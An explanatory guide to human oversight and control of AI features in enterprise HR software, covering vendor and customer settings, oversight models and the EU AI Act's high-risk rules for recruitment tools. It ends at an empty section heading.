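# Human oversight and control of AI features in enterprise software: what compliance programmes require

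## What is an AI feature in business software, and who can control it?

Enterprise SaaS ("software as a service") is software that organisations rent and use over the internet while the vendor runs and updates it. Employers use it for work such as payroll, recruitment, email and sales records. Many of these products now have AI features, which use an AI model for tasks such as summarising a meeting, ranking job applicants, drafting a letter or editing a record. Human oversight means the arrangements that let particular people understand, monitor, override and stop these features while they are in use.

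*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer, Miller and colleagues, 2026) describes human oversight as one safety layer within a larger system of risk management, since it cannot address every risk. Business software makes oversight harder because the people who could intervene work for several companies, and each person can reach only some of the controls.

### One product, many customers

*The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), contains what is still the standard definition of software as a service (SaaS). The vendor pools its computers to serve many customers. Each customer organisation gets a tenant, which is a separate space within the shared product with its own data and settings. The customer does not control the servers, the storage or what the application can do, with the possible exception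 of "limited user-specific application configuration settings". Most of a customer's oversight has to happen through those settings, so the customer can turn off an AI feature only if the vendor has provided a way to do so.

The vendor also keeps changing the product. In 2026 Microsoft introduced a setting that lets its Copilot assistant use models from the AI company Anthropic in Word, Excel and PowerPoint. Microsoft turned the setting on by default for tenants created after 25 March 2026 in the EU, the UK and the EFTA countries. It told administrators, the customers' employees who set what users and AI features may do, to check the setting in their own tenant.

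As the Microsoft case shows, a third company is often behind the feature. BambooHR's *Subcontractor List* (2026) names Anthropic and Cohere as suppliers of the language models in its HR software. When a user clicks the button, the vendor's software typically combines its own instructions with the customer's data, sends the resulting text to the supplier's model, and displays the answer or acts on it. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, points out that a vendor in this position must obey the model supplier's terms while setting terms for its own customers.

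### An HR product with three AI features

In a hypothetical example, several hundred employers rent an HR product. Its vendor rents a language model from a separate supplier and has built three AI features on it. One is an agent, meaning it takes actions in the software over several steps.

| AI feature | What it reads | What it produces | What it can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meeting summariser | The transcript of a meeting | Notes and a list of tasks | Display the notes |
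| Candidate ranker | Each applicant's résumé and the job description | A grade for each applicant and a sorted list | Put applicants higher or lower on the recruiter's list; it cannot send a rejection |
| Records agent | A request in plain language, the employee's record, the employer's rules | A proposed change with a short explanation | Edit addresses, working hours or pay, as far as its permissions allow |

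Workday and Oracle sell products similar to the ranker and the agent. Workday's *Concept* (2023), a help page for HiredScore, explains that the software compares résumés with the job description and gives grades from A to D. Recruiters can then list the most qualified candidates first, though Workday adds that someone with a C or a D might still be a great fit. The agent in Oracle's *Change Working Hours with AI Assistance* looks up an employee's current hours and writes notes explaining the requested change. Once the user submits the change, it goes through whatever approval workflow the employer has configured.

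The same model could power all three invented features, but the consequences of an error differ greatly. Anyone who attended the meeting can spot a bad summary. A bad grade may lose an applicant an interview, quite possibly without anybody noticing, and a bad edit can affect someone's pay.

### Who can change what

The model supplier decides how the model behaves and who may use it. The supplier can retire a model, block some requests or cut off a vendor that breaks its terms. It normally cannot change the ranker's settings in one employer's tenant.

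Those settings exist because the vendor built them. The vendor picks the model, writes the instructions that go with each request, chooses the defaults and can withdraw a feature from everyone. Microsoft notes in its guidance on who is responsible for what that an AI provider "might choose to expose" controls to the customer as configuration options. Sometimes the vendor keeps a control for itself because of the law. The HR software company Dayforce explains in *View Candidate Grades* (2025) that recruiters see only an icon with the letter R, not a grade, for applicants who live in New York City, because of local legal requirements.

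A vendor cannot guarantee that its supplier's model will stay available. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to prevent foreign nationals from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both offline the same day, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Fable 5 returned for general use about two and a half weeks later, but Mythos 5 returned only for US organisations with government approval, according to AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). A vendor that had built its ranker on Fable 5 alone would have had to switch models immediately or go without, and no administrator's setting would have helped.

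Within a customer's tenant, the administrator has the most control. Microsoft lets a customer's administrator disable Anthropic's models entirely, though the customer then loses some features that depend on them. But an administrator cannot rewrite the vendor's instructions to the model or choose a supplier that the vendor doesn't offer. Ordinary users have even less control. A recruiter can ignore the software's grade for an applicant, and in Dayforce's product can replace it, but cannot change how the software grades the next applicant.

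The applicant has the least control of anyone. She has no access to the administrator's screen and may not know that the system grades her. She can choose what to put in her résumé, but any other influence depends on the law where she lives and what the employer chooses to offer. Planners can also easily overlook her. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from an industry coalition on AI security, assigns duties to eight roles, from model provider to user, but includes no role for the person being graded.

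The framework is more useful for deciding who answers for a failure. Under it, each component should have exactly one accountable party. Suppose someone tricks a customer-service chatbot into revealing personal data. CoSAI would hold the model provider accountable for the model's known weakness to such tricks, the application developer for letting the chatbot reach that data, and the organisation using it for deciding which data the chatbot could access. CoSAI expects that without such a split, each company would blame the next. For SaaS, the framework makes the customer responsible for usage policies, training and business rules, and the provider responsible for application design and safety systems.

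### Four kinds of control

A customer who asks for "control" over an AI feature might want any of four things, and a product can offer one without the others.

The most basic form of control is deciding whether the feature runs at all. Dayforce's *Configure the Candidate Grade Enabled Client Property* (2026) describes a setting that turns its grader on or off for the whole organisation. The setting is off by default, so an employer gets no grades unless it turns the grader on.

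Administrators can also control a feature's reach, meaning which data it can read and which actions it can take. In Dayforce, administrators choose a cutoff date, and the software does not learn from applications older than that. Workday's self-service agent works through "skills", which are specific tasks. An administrator must enable at least one skill before anyone can use the agent, and administrators also decide which groups of employees may use each skill. In the invented product, an employer could let the agent correct addresses but give it no access to pay.

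Someone may also have to check the output. For the ranker, that person is a recruiter, who needs more than a letter grade to check it. Dayforce supplies a report card with details of how it graded the candidate. For the agent, it might be a manager who sees the proposed change before it takes effect.

Finally, someone needs to be able to stop the feature or reverse what it did. Workday lets administrators deactivate an agent, which hides it from users, and recommends that they regularly examine the audit log of agent actions, a time-stamped record of who or what did something in the software. Deactivating an agent does not by itself restore the records it has already edited, because somebody needs to know the old values to do that. With the ranker, there may be nothing to restore, and switching it off does not help an applicant whom the recruiter has already passed over.

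CoSAI also divides this work. The application developer has to build the controls for overriding an agent, and the customer has to decide who may use them and train those people.

### In the loop and on the loop

The phrases "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" come up often in discussions of who checks an AI feature and who can stop it, but people use them loosely. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the first phrase to three fields with different concerns. In aviation, the human was there to prevent harm; in the debate over autonomous weapons, to authorise serious actions; and in machine learning, to supply feedback for training.

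Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose a cleaner test based on whether the process can still produce a decision without the person. If it can't, the person is in the loop. If it can, but the person could have prevented, changed or overridden the decision, the person is on the loop. Baum and Laux compare the first arrangement to a gate and the second to a switch. An agent that changes an employee's hours only after a manager approves has a human in the loop. If the change goes through automatically unless the manager vetoes it within ten minutes, the manager is on the loop. The two designs might look nearly identical on screen, but if the manager doesn't respond, the hours change only in the second.

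The ranker is harder to classify because the answer depends on which process one looks at. It grades applications without human action, but an interview invitation needs a recruiter, so the recruiter is in the loop for invitations. If the recruiter opens only applications graded A or B, however, applicants with a D are eliminated without any person contributing to that result. By Baum and Laux's test, there is no human in the loop for those applicants, even if the employer believes that a recruiter makes every decision.

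People on the loop can act at different times, and Baum and Laux distinguish three:

- In real time, as when an HR officer watches the agent's edits arrive and can block one before it takes effect.
- Afterwards, as when the officer reads the log every Friday. This can improve next week's edits but comes too late to prevent last week's.
- In advance, as when an administrator forbids the agent to touch pay and revises the limits in the light of experience. Baum and Laux think this may stay workable for agents that act too fast for anyone to follow.

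Baum and Laux argue that compulsory approval is not always the safer arrangement. Someone who clicks "approve" on everything is in the loop by their definition but provides no oversight. An overseer must be prepared for the job and able to monitor the system and step in, so that the risk really falls. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes similar trade-offs. Approving each decision gives the strongest control, but it is slow and turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high. Monitoring is efficient but relies on attention that fades. The publication also describes a third position, "over the loop", for people who set objectives and review overall results. They can cover far more decisions, but they find out late about harm to any one person. *Data Governance* recommends combining the three according to the stakes, which seems right for a product whose features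 range from meeting notes to pay.

Baum and Laux propose a vocabulary, and they say they did not survey how others use the words. Some papers have adopted it, including *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), but contracts may not follow it. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, for example, requires a "qualified human-in-the-loop" for certain uses, meaning a person with relevant training or experience who meaningfully reviews the output and has the authority to change it. This definition combines a gate with most of what Baum and Laux ask of an overseer. Anyone who finds the phrase in a contract should look for the definition that accompanies it.

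### Laws, standards and contracts

Organisations manage all this through a compliance programme, which is the set of policies, owners, controls and records an organisation uses to meet its obligations and show that it does. "Control" here has the narrower meaning of a specific setting, procedure or check that reduces a risk and that someone can test. "The software will not close a vacancy until a recruiter has recorded a decision on every applicant" is a control, because a tester can try to close a vacancy and see whether the software prevents it, but "Recruiters use their own judgement" is not. Evidence is whatever shows that the control exists and works, such as an export of the settings, a log of the grades that recruiters changed, or the result of that test. CoSAI also counts written policies and outside certificates as evidence.

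The obligations themselves come from three kinds of source, and it is easy to confuse them because they often ask for similar things.

A law binds everyone it covers, whether or not they agreed to it, and courts or regulators enforce it. The EU's AI Act, for instance, places duties on the "provider" of an AI system (usually the vendor) and on the "deployer" that uses it (usually the customer).

A voluntary standard recommends practices that a company can ignore unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. A document's status can also depend on who is using it. NIST prepared its cloud definition for US federal agencies, for example, but private organisations may use it voluntarily. CoSAI's framework has no penalties of its own and leaves consequences to regulation, contracts and internal policy. It advises companies to write remedies into their agreements with vendors.

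Contract terms bind the parties that accepted them, and some of the most specific terms for AI features come from the model suppliers. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version effective 20 November, prohibit automating high-stakes actions in employment and other sensitive areas without human review. A company that breaks the rules can lose its access. OpenAI and Anthropic both say their rules do not replace the law, so a recruiter's review could satisfy the supplier and still fall short of what a court requires.

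The three invented features would face different requirements under Anthropic's terms. The terms cover screening and ranking candidates, so a qualified person would have to review the ranker's output before anyone used it to carry out a decision, and the employer would have to tell applicants that AI was involved. Internal summaries are generally exempt, which would cover ordinary meeting notes but probably not a "summary" that amounts to a verdict on a worker's performance. The review requirement would apply to the agent if it decided who should lose a shift, but not if it only carried out a manager's decision, such as moving an employee to a four-day week.

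## Which AI features count as high-risk under EU law?

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems by the risks they pose and sets the strictest requirements for those it classes as high-risk. Article 14, for example, requires vendors to build human oversight into high-risk features. Customers can still buy and use these features.

Under Article 6, an AI feature can count as high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI in products that already need outside safety checks. Article 6(2) covers uses listed in Annex III, which is how HR software qualifies.

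The most detailed guide to the list is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow them. They were originally due on 2 February 2026, according to the law firm Arendt. The compliance company Secure Privacy reports that the Commission took comments until 23 July and said it would adopt the final version by the end of the year. As of early December it appears not to have done so, so the guidelines' interpretations could still change.

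### What the vendor intends a feature to do

Classification starts from a feature's intended purpose, which the Act defines as "the use for which that system is intended by the provider". The vendor's instructions, sales materials and technical documents show this purpose. The choice of model and its accuracy don't affect the classification. The vendor has to classify the feature before putting it on the market, so a feature can be high-risk before anyone has used it. Having a candidate ranker off by default does not change its class.

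Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A feature in one of these areas counts as high-risk under Annex III only if it matches a specific use on the annex's exhaustive list.

The list has two entries for employment. Point 4(a) covers recruitment and selection, including targeted job advertisements, filtering of applications and evaluation of candidates. Point 4(b) covers AI used to make decisions about existing workers' terms of work, promotion or dismissal, to monitor or evaluate their performance and behaviour, or to allocate tasks based on behaviour or personal traits. Both entries can cover freelancers and platform workers.

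The European Commission reads several of these words broadly. In its view, a feature evaluates candidates if it appreciably influences the hiring process, such as by putting some applications first, even if it never decides who gets the job. A failure to act, such as not promoting someone, can count as a decision about a worker. The terms of work include pay, working time and leave, but the Commission leaves out minor daily management, such as who gets which office or when people have lunch. A scheduler that gives the best shifts to punctual, highly rated workers would be high-risk, but one that only checks who is available and who holds a forklift permit would not.

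### The exceptions

A feature on the list can still escape the class under Article 6(3) if the vendor intends it for one of these tasks:

- a narrow procedural task, such as finding duplicate documents;
- improving the result of work that a person has already finished;
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
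- preparing for an assessment, for example by indexing or searching files.

All four exceptions exist because such a feature does not materially influence the decision. The Commission wants them read narrowly because they remove rules that protect people's fundamental rights. In its view, a tool that files documents by type performs a procedural task, but one that labels them "useful" or "less useful" makes a value judgement. Finding the relevant law for an official can count as preparation, but recommending an outcome in a particular case cannot.

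The draft has many worked examples, including these from HR:

| Feature | Class under the draft | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checks a lawyer's bar membership against the official register | Exempt | It only confirms a fact |
| Schedules interviews | Exempt | It only handles logistics |
| Organises CVs in a database that recruiters search | Exempt | It has no material impact on selection |
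| Searches websites and CV databases and produces a shortlist | High-risk | It filters and identifies candidates |
| Writes a job description from tasks and qualifications that a recruiter has set | Exempt | The recruiter has set the requirements |
| Writes a job description and chooses the qualifications itself | High-risk | It can affect applicants' prospects |
| Polishes the language of a finished promotion report | Exempt | The manager has already decided |
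| Matches staff with free desks | Not on the list | It does not affect employment rights |

Recruiters supply the search criteria for both the CV database and the shortlisting tool, but the shortlisting tool also selects the applicants. A database that sorted applicants by how well they fit the job would be hard to defend as exempt.

None of the exceptions applies to a listed feature that profiles people. The Act uses the definition of profiling from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law: automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work, reliability or behaviour. Sorting people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling, but predicting who will do well in a job is. Excluding profiling fits the reasoning behind the exceptions, because a judgement about a person usually influences the next judgement somebody makes about them.

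The rule can also apply to tools that evaluate recruiters instead of applicants. In one of the Commission's examples, a tool detects hiring decisions that depart from the company's past pattern. This tool could fit the third exception, but it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. That counts as profiling, so the exception does not apply.

Vendors decide for themselves whether an exception applies. They must write down their reasons before launch and register the feature in an EU database, where customers can check it before they buy. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register. Authorities can ask for the written assessment, order changes, and penalise a vendor that misclassified a feature to avoid the rules. Fines for breaking the Act can reach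 €15 million or 3% of global annual turnover, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026).

### Classifying the three HR features

The candidate ranker is high-risk, and it is the easiest of the invented features to classify. Its purpose is to grade and sort applicants, which point 4(a) covers, and the European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software as an example of high-risk AI. The vendor could not rely on the argument that the ranker only prepares the recruiter's decision, because grading an applicant is already an evaluation. The ranker could not use an exception anyway, because it profiles people by using personal data to predict who would suit the job.

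A meeting summariser is not high-risk if the vendor intends it for ordinary meetings, because Annex III of the EU AI Act doesn't list that use. The vendor doesn't need an exception and has nothing to register. The summariser could be high-risk if the vendor sold it for job interviews. A version that only records what candidates say might qualify for an exception, but one that rates their answers would not. If the summariser also inferred employees' emotions from their voices, the Act would ban that use unless it was for medical or safety reasons.

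Whether the records agent is high-risk depends on what it decides. Correcting an address is not on the list. Pay and working hours are terms of employment, so for changes to those the vendor has to ask who makes the decision. If a manager has already agreed that an employee will work four days a week and the agent only enters the change, the agent arguably decides nothing, or at most performs a narrow procedural task. The closest example in the draft, which the Commission would exempt, is a tool that tells a manager when a fixed-term contract is about to end.

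If the employee asks for Fridays off and the agent works out whether to grant the request, this comes under point 4(b) even if a manager clicks "approve". The Commission includes cases where a person formally takes the decision but relies significantly on the system's output. No exception seems to apply, because the agent recommends an outcome for a particular employee.

A vendor that wants to keep the agent out of the high-risk class therefore has to limit what the agent does and make its documents match those limits. Splitting a high-risk feature into harmless-looking parts doesn't avoid the classification, because the Commission treats components, including those in agents, as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. The summariser becomes part of a high-risk system if its interview notes feed into the ranker's grades, but not if it is genuinely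 separate and merely in the same product.

### Human review and general-purpose assistants

According to the European Commission, requiring a recruiter to review every grade does not lower the risk class of a system that ranks job candidates, because the review does not change what the system is for. Human oversight is itself a requirement for high-risk systems. A person's involvement affects the classification only as evidence that the AI's own task is procedural, preparatory or an improvement to finished work.

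The draft applies this to a ranking tool similar to the invented one. Recruiters can review and override its rankings, but it is still high-risk because the rankings are a primary input to their decisions. In another example, a person formally reviews background checks on applicants, but employers may exclude applicants flagged as "high risk" before anyone opens their files.

A drawback of the Commission's position is that a vendor gets no credit in the classification for making careful review easy. But giving credit would be hard to administer, because the vendor has to classify the ranker before launch, when it cannot know how carefully each customer's recruiters will work.

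The draft's treatment of general-purpose assistants is more open to dispute. Suppose the HR product also has a chat assistant that can answer questions about any document, including résumés. The European Commission would look at the assistant's terms, instructions, technical documents and marketing together. If they present it as useful for almost anything and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes those uses and it counts as high-risk, particularly where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the sales page shows the assistant comparing candidates. A policy like Anthropic's, which allows candidate screening as long as a qualified person reviews the output, presumably wouldn't count as an exclusion.

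Vendors can object that the Act distinguishes a system's intended purpose from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which by definition lies outside that purpose. The draft comes close to treating a vendor's silence about a use as intent, and almost any capable assistant can rank résumés if someone asks it to. But the Act's definition of intended purpose includes promotional material, so authorities can reasonably hold a vendor to its advertising if it promotes an assistant for every task. A court could accept either argument. The safer course for the vendor is to name the excluded uses in every document and keep them out of its demonstrations.

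### When a customer becomes the provider

The employer is normally the deployer of these features, but under Article 25(1) it can take on the vendor's duties as provider in three ways:

- **Rebranding:** it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk feature, for example by presenting the ranker to applicants as its own product. The employer and the vendor can agree by contract to divide the duties differently.
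- **Modifying:** it makes a substantial modification to a high-risk feature, which remains high-risk. Replacing the ranker's model with one trained on the employer's own past hires would probably qualify.
- **Repurposing:** it changes the purpose of an ordinary feature so that the feature becomes high-risk, for example by using the meeting summariser to score staff for their annual appraisals.

Repurposing is the easiest to do by accident because it needs no technical work. How much use counts as repurposing is unclear, and a single manager's experiment may not be enough. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

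The original vendor then stops being the provider of that system, but it still has to help the new provider. The European Parliament and Council specified in 2026 that this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and ways the system fails, and access for testing. The vendor does not have to help if it clearly specified that customers must not turn the feature into a high-risk one. An employer that ignored such a clause would have to meet a provider's duties for software it does not run, without any right to the documents it needs, so customers have reason to check for the clause before they buy.

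The vendor is the provider of the ranker even though another company built the model, so it needs that company's help to comply. Article 25(4) requires the two companies to agree in writing on the necessary information, technical access and other assistance. Since the 2026 amendment, breaches of these duties to cooperate can lead to fines.

### Dates, and software already on the market

After the 2026 amendment, the main dates for business software are these:

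| Date | What applies |
| --- | --- |
| 2 February 2025 | AI literacy duties and the first bans, including the ban on emotion recognition at work |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act, including the transparency duties in Article 50 |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of AI-generated content by systems that were on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses, including employment |
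| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

The rules for Annex III were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and by October 2026 had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. Banks welcomed the extra time (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*).

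Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply does not have to comply unless its design changes significantly afterwards. For the ranker, that date is 2 December 2027. The exemption covers both the vendor and the employers who use the system. For systems intended for public authorities, it ends on 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

The European Parliament and Council explain this rule in terms of "units". If a company has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the cut-off, it can sell more as long as the design stays the same. This is easy to apply to manufactured machines, but SaaS customers all use one service that the vendor keeps changing. The natural equivalent is that a vendor whose ranker was live with one employer in November 2027 could sign up others in 2028 without meeting the high-risk requirements. After the first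 significant design change, the vendor would have to comply in full, including a conformity assessment, the formal check that a system meets the requirements.

The amendment does not define "significant" and does not address weekly updates or a long series of small changes. Fixing a typo on the ranker's results page is surely not a significant change to its design. A new model, new grading criteria or an extension to video interviews probably would be. A small edit to the instructions that go with each résumé is harder to judge, because it could change many applicants' grades without changing anything the recruiter sees. A sensible vendor would test whether an update alters the grades, but no authority has endorsed that test.

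The vendor may not control when the exemption ends. If its supplier retires the model, the vendor has to move the ranker to another one, which could itself be a significant change. Keeping the exemption could also mean delaying improvements, including fixes for unfair grades. For software that changes every week, the exemption is a weak basis for a long-term plan. A vendor that wants to rely on it should save a full description of the ranker's design on 2 December 2027 and record why each later update is not significant. Other laws still apply while the exemption lasts, including Article 22 of the GDPR on automated decisions.

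### Duties that do not depend on the high-risk class

Article 4, on AI literacy, applies to providers and deployers of all AI systems, so it covers the summariser as well as the ranker. It originally required them to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. The European Parliament and Council softened this duty in July 2026, after stakeholders objected that such a strict requirement did not suit every kind of organisation. Companies must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate AI systems for them, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The measures must still take account of people's knowledge, how they will use the system and whom it will affect, so a recruiter who uses the ranker should probably get different training from someone who only reads meeting notes.

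Article 50 sets transparency duties for AI that talks to people or generates content, whether or not the system is high-risk. The 2026 amendment did not postpone the duty to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot. The Commission published guidelines on Article 50 on 20 July 2026, less than two weeks before the duties began to apply (Piñeiro, 2026, *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*).

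If a feature interacts directly with people, the vendor must design it so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The records agent takes requests in plain language, so it should not look like a colleague in the HR department. Vendors of features that generate text, images, audio or video must also mark the output in a form that software can detect. Features that help with standard editing are exempt. This exception clearly covers a spelling corrector, but is harder to apply to a summariser that writes its own notes. Vendors whose generators were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to add the marking.

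Employers that use AI to make a deepfake, such as a realistic video of the chief executive welcoming new staff, must themselves disclose that it is artificial.

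## What must the vendor and the customer each do for a high-risk feature?

For a high-risk feature such as the candidate ranker, the AI Act requires the vendor to build a product that people can oversee (Article 14) and the employer to provide people to oversee it (Article 26). Article 13 regulates the manual that the vendor gives the employer. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the July 2026 amendment did not change the wording of these three articles.

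These duties don't cover the meeting summariser in ordinary use, or the records agent while it only enters changes a manager has already decided on.

### What the vendor has to make possible

Article 14(1) requires the vendor to design the ranker so that "natural persons" can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Natural persons are human beings, so a second AI model that double-checks the grades could be useful but would not satisfy the article alone. Checks by the vendor's engineers before launch would not be enough either. As *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) points out, the article requires that a person be able to override the system, not that one be present. In principle, a vendor can comply even if no recruiter at any customer ever changes a grade.

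Oversight under Article 14(2) is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the vendor has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy. If tests show that the ranker marks people down for career breaks, the vendor should fix the ranker and use a warning to recruiters only as a fallback. The vendor also has to plan for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", such as an employer never opening applications graded below B even though the manual tells it to open them.

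Article 14(3) requires oversight measures that match the risks, the system's level of autonomy and the context of use. This is awkward for a SaaS vendor because one employer may use the ranker to hire six people a year and another to hire six thousand. The vendor can design for its most demanding customers or offer settings that each customer can tighten.

Article 14(5) applies only to remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. The Act has no such rule for hiring, so one recruiter per application is enough.

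### The five abilities, on the ranker's screen

Article 14(4) lists what the reviewers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". It doesn't prescribe a design, but the vendor of the invented ranker might approach it like this:

| Reviewers must be able to | On the screen | In the manual |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it | The spread of grades for each vacancy, with an alert if it suddenly shifts | The jobs and types of résumé the vendor tested, and where the ranker does badly |
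| (b) Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output | The résumé first, and the grade only after the recruiter has noted an opinion | A description of the bias, with examples of wrong grades |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | The job requirements that raised or lowered the grade, linked to passages in the résumé | What an A or a D means, and what it doesn't mean |
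| (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | An unsorted list, a box for replacing the grade, and a button that puts a rejected applicant back on the list | Who may use each function, and what then happens to the application |
| (e) Intervene or stop the system safely | A stop control for one vacancy or the whole tenant | What happens to applications that arrive after the stop |

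Monitoring needs its own page because a recruiter who looks at one application at a time can't see a pattern. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes how typical screening software extracts information from the résumé and the job description, converts both into a comparable form, scores the applicants, and ranks them into a shortlist for a recruiter. Extraction is still difficult because résumé layouts vary so much. If the software misses a column that lists someone's last three jobs, the recruiter sees only a low score. Displaying the extracted information next to the original résumé would help the recruiter notice such errors.

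The wording on automation bias requires only that reviewers be able to "remain aware" of it, so a warning at the top of the screen would arguably be enough. But people can know about a bias and still have it. Hiding the grade until the recruiter has formed an opinion is a more serious attempt to reduce the bias, though it takes up some of the time the employer bought the ranker to save.

How much the vendor can explain depends on how the ranker produces its grades. Punzi and colleagues note that older software, which looks for overlapping keywords, is comparatively transparent but poor at capturing meaning. With a language model, it is harder to tell what produced a grade. If the model also writes the reasons shown to the recruiter, the vendor should test them, for example by deleting the qualification given as the reason for an A, running the résumé again, and checking whether the grade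 drops.

The Act does not define "disregard", "override" and "reverse", but the differences matter in a product. A recruiter who disregards a grade reads the résumé as if there were no grade. A recruiter who overrides it replaces the D with a B, and the new grade has to carry through to every later step, including any automatic filter. Reversing means undoing an effect the grade has already had. The software can put an applicant back on the list, but if she has already received a rejection email, somebody has to write to her again. A vendor can make reversal much easier by holding rejection emails for a few days.

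Article 14(4)(e) calls for a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state". A ranker stopped partway through its work may not be in a safe state. If it has graded 250 of 400 applications and the list puts ungraded applicants at the bottom, the stop harms the other 150. A better design would hide all the grades for that vacancy, list everyone by date of application, keep accepting new applications, and block any automatic step that relies on a grade.

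### What the vendor builds and what it leaves to the customer

Article 14(3) lets the vendor build oversight measures into the product "when technically feasible", identify measures that are appropriate for the customer to carry out, or do both.

The ranker runs on the vendor's servers, so the vendor has to build the stop button and the explanation panel. Only the employer can decide who reviews applications, how many each reviewer gets, and whose decision stands when a recruiter and a hiring manager disagree.

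The vendor could build other measures into the product or leave them to the customer. To get recruiters to look at low grades, the vendor could program the ranker to mix a few random D applications into each recruiter's list, or it could write in the manual that someone should read ten of them for each vacancy. The built-in version works even if everybody forgets about it, but the manual instruction is cheaper for the vendor and moves the work and some of the blame to the customer.

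The customer learns about all this from the instructions for use. Under Article 13 these must be "concise, complete, correct and clear", which is a lot to ask of one document, and they can be digital. For the ranker, they would have to include:

- its intended purpose;
- how accurate it is, how the vendor measured this, and what makes it less accurate;
- known or foreseeable circumstances, including misuse, that could put people's rights at risk;
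- where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups of people, and what input it needs;
- information that helps recruiters interpret a grade;
- the human oversight measures, including those for the employer to carry out;
- changes that the vendor planned in advance, and necessary maintenance and updates;
- where relevant, how to collect and read the logs.

Accuracy is hard to state for a ranker because nobody has a definitive list of the best applicants. A vendor might report how often the ranker's grades match those of experienced recruiters. But a ranker that had copied those recruiters' prejudices would score very well on that measure, so the manual should explain what the number means.

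The vendor may also lack information about its supplier's model. Punzi and colleagues worked with staff at the bank Intesa Sanpaolo to develop questions that help vendors of recruitment software check their compliance with Articles 9 to 15. They focus on the hardest case, a ranker built on another company's general-purpose model. If the supplier doesn't disclose enough, the vendor can't gather the evidence it needs, the employer may struggle to oversee the ranker, and applicants bear the consequences. The vendor's best chance to get this information is the written agreement with the supplier that Article 25(4) requires.

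### What the employer has to do

Under Article 26(2), the employer must assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The Act doesn't specify training hours or a maximum number of applications per person, so the employer must decide what is necessary. For the ranker, a competent reviewer presumably knows the job well enough to judge a résumé without help. Her training should cover the weaknesses described in the manual. She lacks authority if she needs a director's permission to interview someone with a D, and she arguably lacks support if she has 300 applications to check by Friday.

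The employer must also take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to use the ranker according to the instructions. It must make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative for the ranker's purpose. For example, the employer writes the job descriptions, and if a description for a desk job still demands a driving licence, the grades will be bad however good the ranker is.

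Article 26(5) then requires the employer to monitor the ranker on the basis of the instructions. If the employer has reason to think that the ranker may present a risk even when people use it as instructed, the employer must suspend use and tell the vendor or distributor and the authority without undue delay. "Risk" here is a term that comes from EU product law and means a potential for harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable, so one odd grade would not normally be enough. If an HR officer notices that women returning from parental leave almost always get a D, the employer can't keep using the ranker while it waits for the vendor to send a fix, so it needs another way to fill the vacancy.

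The employer has a separate duty to report serious incidents. It must immediately inform the vendor, and then any importer or distributor and the authorities. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, as well as events such as injuries and power cuts. Rejecting applicants in breach of EU discrimination law could therefore be a serious incident.

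Employers have two duties to inform the people whom a high-risk system affects. Article 26(7) requires them to inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using the system at the workplace. This would clearly apply to an agent that decides who gets Fridays off. Article 26(11) requires them to tell people when they use a system listed in Annex III to make or help make decisions about them, which covers outside applicants who are not yet workers. Article 26 doesn't give works councils a veto, but Article 2(11) lets EU countries keep or introduce rules that protect workers better.

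The employer must also cooperate with the authorities and keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. A public authority must also check that the ranker is in the EU database and may not use the ranker if it is not.

### Do customers have to carry out the vendor's measures?

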